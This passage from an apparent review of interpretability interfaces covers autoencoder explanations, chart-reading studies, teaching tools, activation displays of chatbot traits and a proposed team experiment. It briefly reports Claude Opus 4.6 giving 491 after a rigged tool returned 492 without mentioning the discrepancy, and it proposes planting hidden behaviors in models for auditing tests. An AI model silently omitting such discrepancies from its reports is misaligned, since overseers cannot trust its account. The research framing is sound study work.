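An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this. The experimenters trained one autoencoder normally and started another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The second scored 0.68, almost as high as the first's 0.70, even though 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough for a decent reconstruction. The normal autoencoder was unreliable too, with only 7.6% of its claims plausible by the end of training. The experimenters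 used a small, older model and little data. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about general themes and 24% of claims about specific details were plausible.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard training makes explanations more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also adds unsupported details. They limited these additions by having explanations predict a range of possible activations instead of a single one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced false claims, but found that long training can make the explanations worse for some kinds of auditing.

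Verbal explanations also leave out structure, because an autoencoder describes what one activation contains but not how the model computed it or how information combines across layers. In one case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went back to an attribution graph, which showed features for a number ending in 91 already active in the original question.

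The text also needs its own interface. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every explanation for even a short conversation is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes over details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby words. Such repetition is hard to spot in a long column of text, so the researchers built viewers in which clicking on a word brings up its explanation, and a table that shows how often each claim recurs. Adam Pearce, the former news graphics developer, co-wrote the paper.

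## Surveys, interviews and user tests

The papers on activation atlases, attribution graphs and attention heads are all by people describing their own tools, and the Distill editors were describing their own journal. Other researchers have watched people use interfaces, interviewed the people who build them and tested what users learned. Few of the participants were interpretability researchers, so the results are only indirect evidence about whom a research team should hire.

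### Charts that people trusted but could not explain

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied whether data scientists could catch mistakes with two widely used tools, InterpretML and SHAP. Both tools show how much each input, such as a person's age or education, contributed to a prediction. Unlike an attribution graph, neither tool shows features inside a neural network.

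The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems they often had at work, then built these problems into an exercise based on census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so the model's predictions spiked at that age. Eleven people at a large technology company worked through the data with one of the tools. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant accepted the spike at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

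A survey of 197 data scientists followed. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were no more likely to voice suspicions or call it unready for use. About two-thirds of all participants thought the model was ready. Depending on the chart, 1.9% to 5.6% could accurately explain what the score axis meant, and roughly half did not understand it at all.

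InterpretML users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and reported less mental effort, although the two tools explained different kinds of model. People with more machine learning experience also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues concluded that specialists in machine learning and human-computer interaction should ideally work together from the start. This is similar to the argument for embedded designers, but they did not test it by comparing tools built in different ways.

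No one seems to have directly replicated the study, but later experiments have found related problems. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people online with four kinds of explanation and found that participants read information into the explanations that was not there.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a deliberately unfair model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts a pass for everyone (94.8%). They showed 83 lay people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little more than each candidate's profile and the prediction, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a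 third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the first group did. Both groups with extra information rated it fairer on race. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. No participant worked out that the model used only race and gender. The experiment shows that a display can mislead people even when all its numbers are correct. It can't show which addition was most persuasive, and experts might have been more skeptical.

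*Visualizing Interpretability* (Davis, 2025) includes a survey of interpretability researchers, but its one chart of answers shows only two responses. Davis also describes a single interview, with the Harvard doctoral student Shivam Raval, who valued interactive visualizations for forming and checking hypotheses but worried that researchers might be reluctant to try new tools. This evidence can suggest ideas for a tool, but is too limited to show what the field needs. Davis then designed a prototype that combines several views of a network's activations, and had not yet tested it with users.

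### What makes collaboration difficult

For *Collaborating across Domains and Roles* (2025), Xing, Ortoleva and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had worked on visualization projects. The interviewees included visualization researchers, software engineers, scientists, artists and historians. Four had a background in AI, two of them in making AI systems explainable.

Several tensions arose because people wanted different things from a project. One visualization researcher disliked collaborators treating the team as a service that builds tools on request, and wanted a chance to innovate too. A historian felt that visualization experts did not always trust his instincts about what would be useful. Engineers who joined after the main design decisions had to work with shifting requirements without knowing the reasons behind them. Participants from AI and the applied sciences found communication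 easier, but one warned that the same technical term can mean different things in different fields. A statistician pointed out that a tool built for one model may be hard to adapt when the model changes, which is also a risk in interpretability.

Participants found it useful to look at real data early, make rough sketches before programming, and let the subject specialist draw too. When a specialist said only that a design was "interesting", asking them to compare two versions could reveal what they preferred. Xing and colleagues also recommend deciding early whether to build a quick prototype or a tool that someone will have to maintain.

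Some of this evidence supports bringing designers and engineers in early, but not necessarily keeping everyone together throughout. The historian worked closely with the designers when he had a clear idea of what he wanted. When the problem was vaguer, he preferred to explain his needs, leave the designers to explore, and return to judge the results. Embedding a designer could also produce a tool that suits the team but is hard for everyone else to understand, because specialists who get better at reading complex charts may approve designs that outsiders can't follow.

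One visualization researcher thought it extremely difficult to find people with all the necessary skills, much as Distill's editors did. Xing and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and relied on what people remembered. The interviews are a good guide to what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does or whether a different team would have produced better work.

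### Ease of use and learning

*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive guide to vision transformers, image models that divide a picture into patches. Six computer science students, five of whom already knew something about the subject, explored it for about 20 minutes. They gave it an average of 90.42 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, and rated their workload at 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students said the guide made the model easier to understand, but nobody tested their knowledge or compared the guide with a textbook.

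The designers adapted the model to use a 3 × 3 grid of patches, where a typical model might use 14 × 14, so that every attention weight would fit on the screen. They acknowledge that attention may behave differently at the normal size. The smaller grid probably makes the guide easier to follow, but students are learning about a slightly unusual model.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge. PatchLens lets people without a technical background experiment on a large language model. A grid shows which word the model's internal state is closest to at each layer, and the user can drag an activation from one prompt into another. For example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but dragging in the right activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris".

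The researchers randomly assigned 61 people to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an established guide to how language models are built. PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 out of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.78 questions in Transformer Explainer's favor to 0.34 in PatchLens's. The study was too small to settle which tool taught more, but it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. One question used vocabulary that only Transformer Explainer taught, and excluding it shrank the gap from 1.22 questions to 0.91.

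PatchLens users reported slightly less mental demand than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. This may be a sign of curiosity, but PatchLens does nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example.

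Lincroft and colleagues review earlier studies of interactive teaching, which had mixed results. Transformer Explainer's users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people given blog posts or videos, which is good evidence that an interface can improve communication. Another experiment compared interactive articles with static versions of the same content. The interactive ones improved understanding of three topics, including fairness, but scores on language models fell in every group, even among people who received no tutorial. Adam Pearce, an experienced designer, made the interactive article on language models. The article probably did not cause the decline, since scores also fell without it, but it did not prevent the decline either.

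None of this evidence measures how quickly people make discoveries. In an early PatchLens workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used a programming notebook to examine a language model. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but they struggled to design experiments that would show whether it was a general pattern. One was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". An easier interface would have reduced the programming, but the students would still have needed to learn how to test a hypothesis.

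### Showing users a chatbot's activations

In October 2026, Neuronpedia announced Drift Calibrator, an interface made with the MIT Media Lab, on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. The research behind it is probably *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which includes the largest user test described here of an interface based on a language model's activations. The interface displays six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, as a chatbot talks to a user.

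To measure a trait, the researchers compared the model's average activations when it expressed the trait with those when it expressed the opposite. The difference is a direction *v*. If *a* is the activation just before the chatbot replies, the raw score is

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

A higher score means the activation points further in the direction of the trait. The researchers then rescaled the scores so users could compare traits.

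Each of 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot. No one saw a chart during the first. During the second, one group saw no chart, another saw a chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message. Afterward, participants rated the chatbot on each trait. Those who saw either chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the average activation scores than those who saw none. The changing chart helped more than the fixed one. Only participants without a chart grew more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot.

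This is encouraging, but the test judged people's answers against the same activation scores that the charts displayed. Karny and colleagues reply that users had to judge the whole conversation and could not simply copy one reading. But someone who trusted the changing chart could still do well if it was wrong about the chatbot's behavior. One participant ignored the chart, read the replies and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". The participant may have been right, but the researchers counted this as a large error because the chatbot's activation scores were unempathetic throughout.

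The researchers had checked the scores against instructions that asked the chatbot for each trait at a level from 1 to 10, and found a close match. This shows that the scores reflect what the chatbot was told to do, but not that they are a better guide to a real conversation than the text itself.

### Whether built-in checks help

Designers can argue that a good interface should let people check what they see by linking to the raw data and letting them change the model and watch the result. Such checks have helped researchers, who in one case used a second plot to find a mislabeled addition feature in an attribution graph. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built ConceptViz, which lets interpretability researchers search for a feature and then test it by steering the model. They concluded from two usage scenarios and a user study that it streamlines finding and validating features.

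The other studies give less reason for confidence. The eleven people Kaur and colleagues observed had access to the dataset but still missed most of the problems. One ran several tests on the data, found that the results agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded "All's good!" The results matched SHAP because the mistake was in the data itself. The most complete display that Correll and colleagues tested included real cases from the training data, but it showed those candidates' actual exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide how the model treated Black men.

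PatchLens users could test the model by intervening on it, but they rated their own understanding higher than their test scores on six of nine topics. Transformer Explainer users did so on one topic. Lincroft and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, and the tools differed in many other ways, so the interventions may not have caused the overconfidence.

A test of whether checks help would need to compare how people use the same interface with and without them, and include some misleading displays. None of these studies reports such a test. Until someone runs one, the designers' answer is only plausible, and it depends on users knowing which check to run and what the result means.

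### A feasible experiment on research teams

These studies also do not compare research teams with and without an embedded designer. A full comparison over several years would be very expensive, but a one-week experiment could test part of the claim. The organizers would randomly assign each pair of interpretability researchers a designer for the week, a third researcher for the week, or a third researcher whom a designer replaces after three days. All teams would have the same AI coding tools and standard viewers.

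The organizers should train hidden behaviors into several models, so that they know what there is to find, rather than ask teams to rediscover a published result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the problems with testing AI agents on published results. The agents may have memorized the original analysis, which may also be subjective or incomplete. The organizers could record how long each team takes to identify a behavior and confirm it by intervention, and how many false claims the team makes. To measure communication, they could give each team's report to new readers and ask them to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar prompts. Some questions should be unanswerable from the report, to test whether readers notice.

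For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two kinds of team, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting a large difference of 0.8 would take about 25 teams per group, and detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 63. With 25 teams per group, the whole experiment would need 75 teams and 225 weeks of work, or a little over four years of one person's time. The organizers would also need many designers, because a result based on two or three could reflect their individual talent.

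A designer has little time to learn the science in a week, so a disappointing result would not rule out benefits from a longer appointment. A lab that already plans to hire designers for several teams could test for those benefits by randomly choosing which teams get one first and recording how long each team takes to confirm new findings before and after its designer arrives. With only a few teams, the test could detect only a very large effect.
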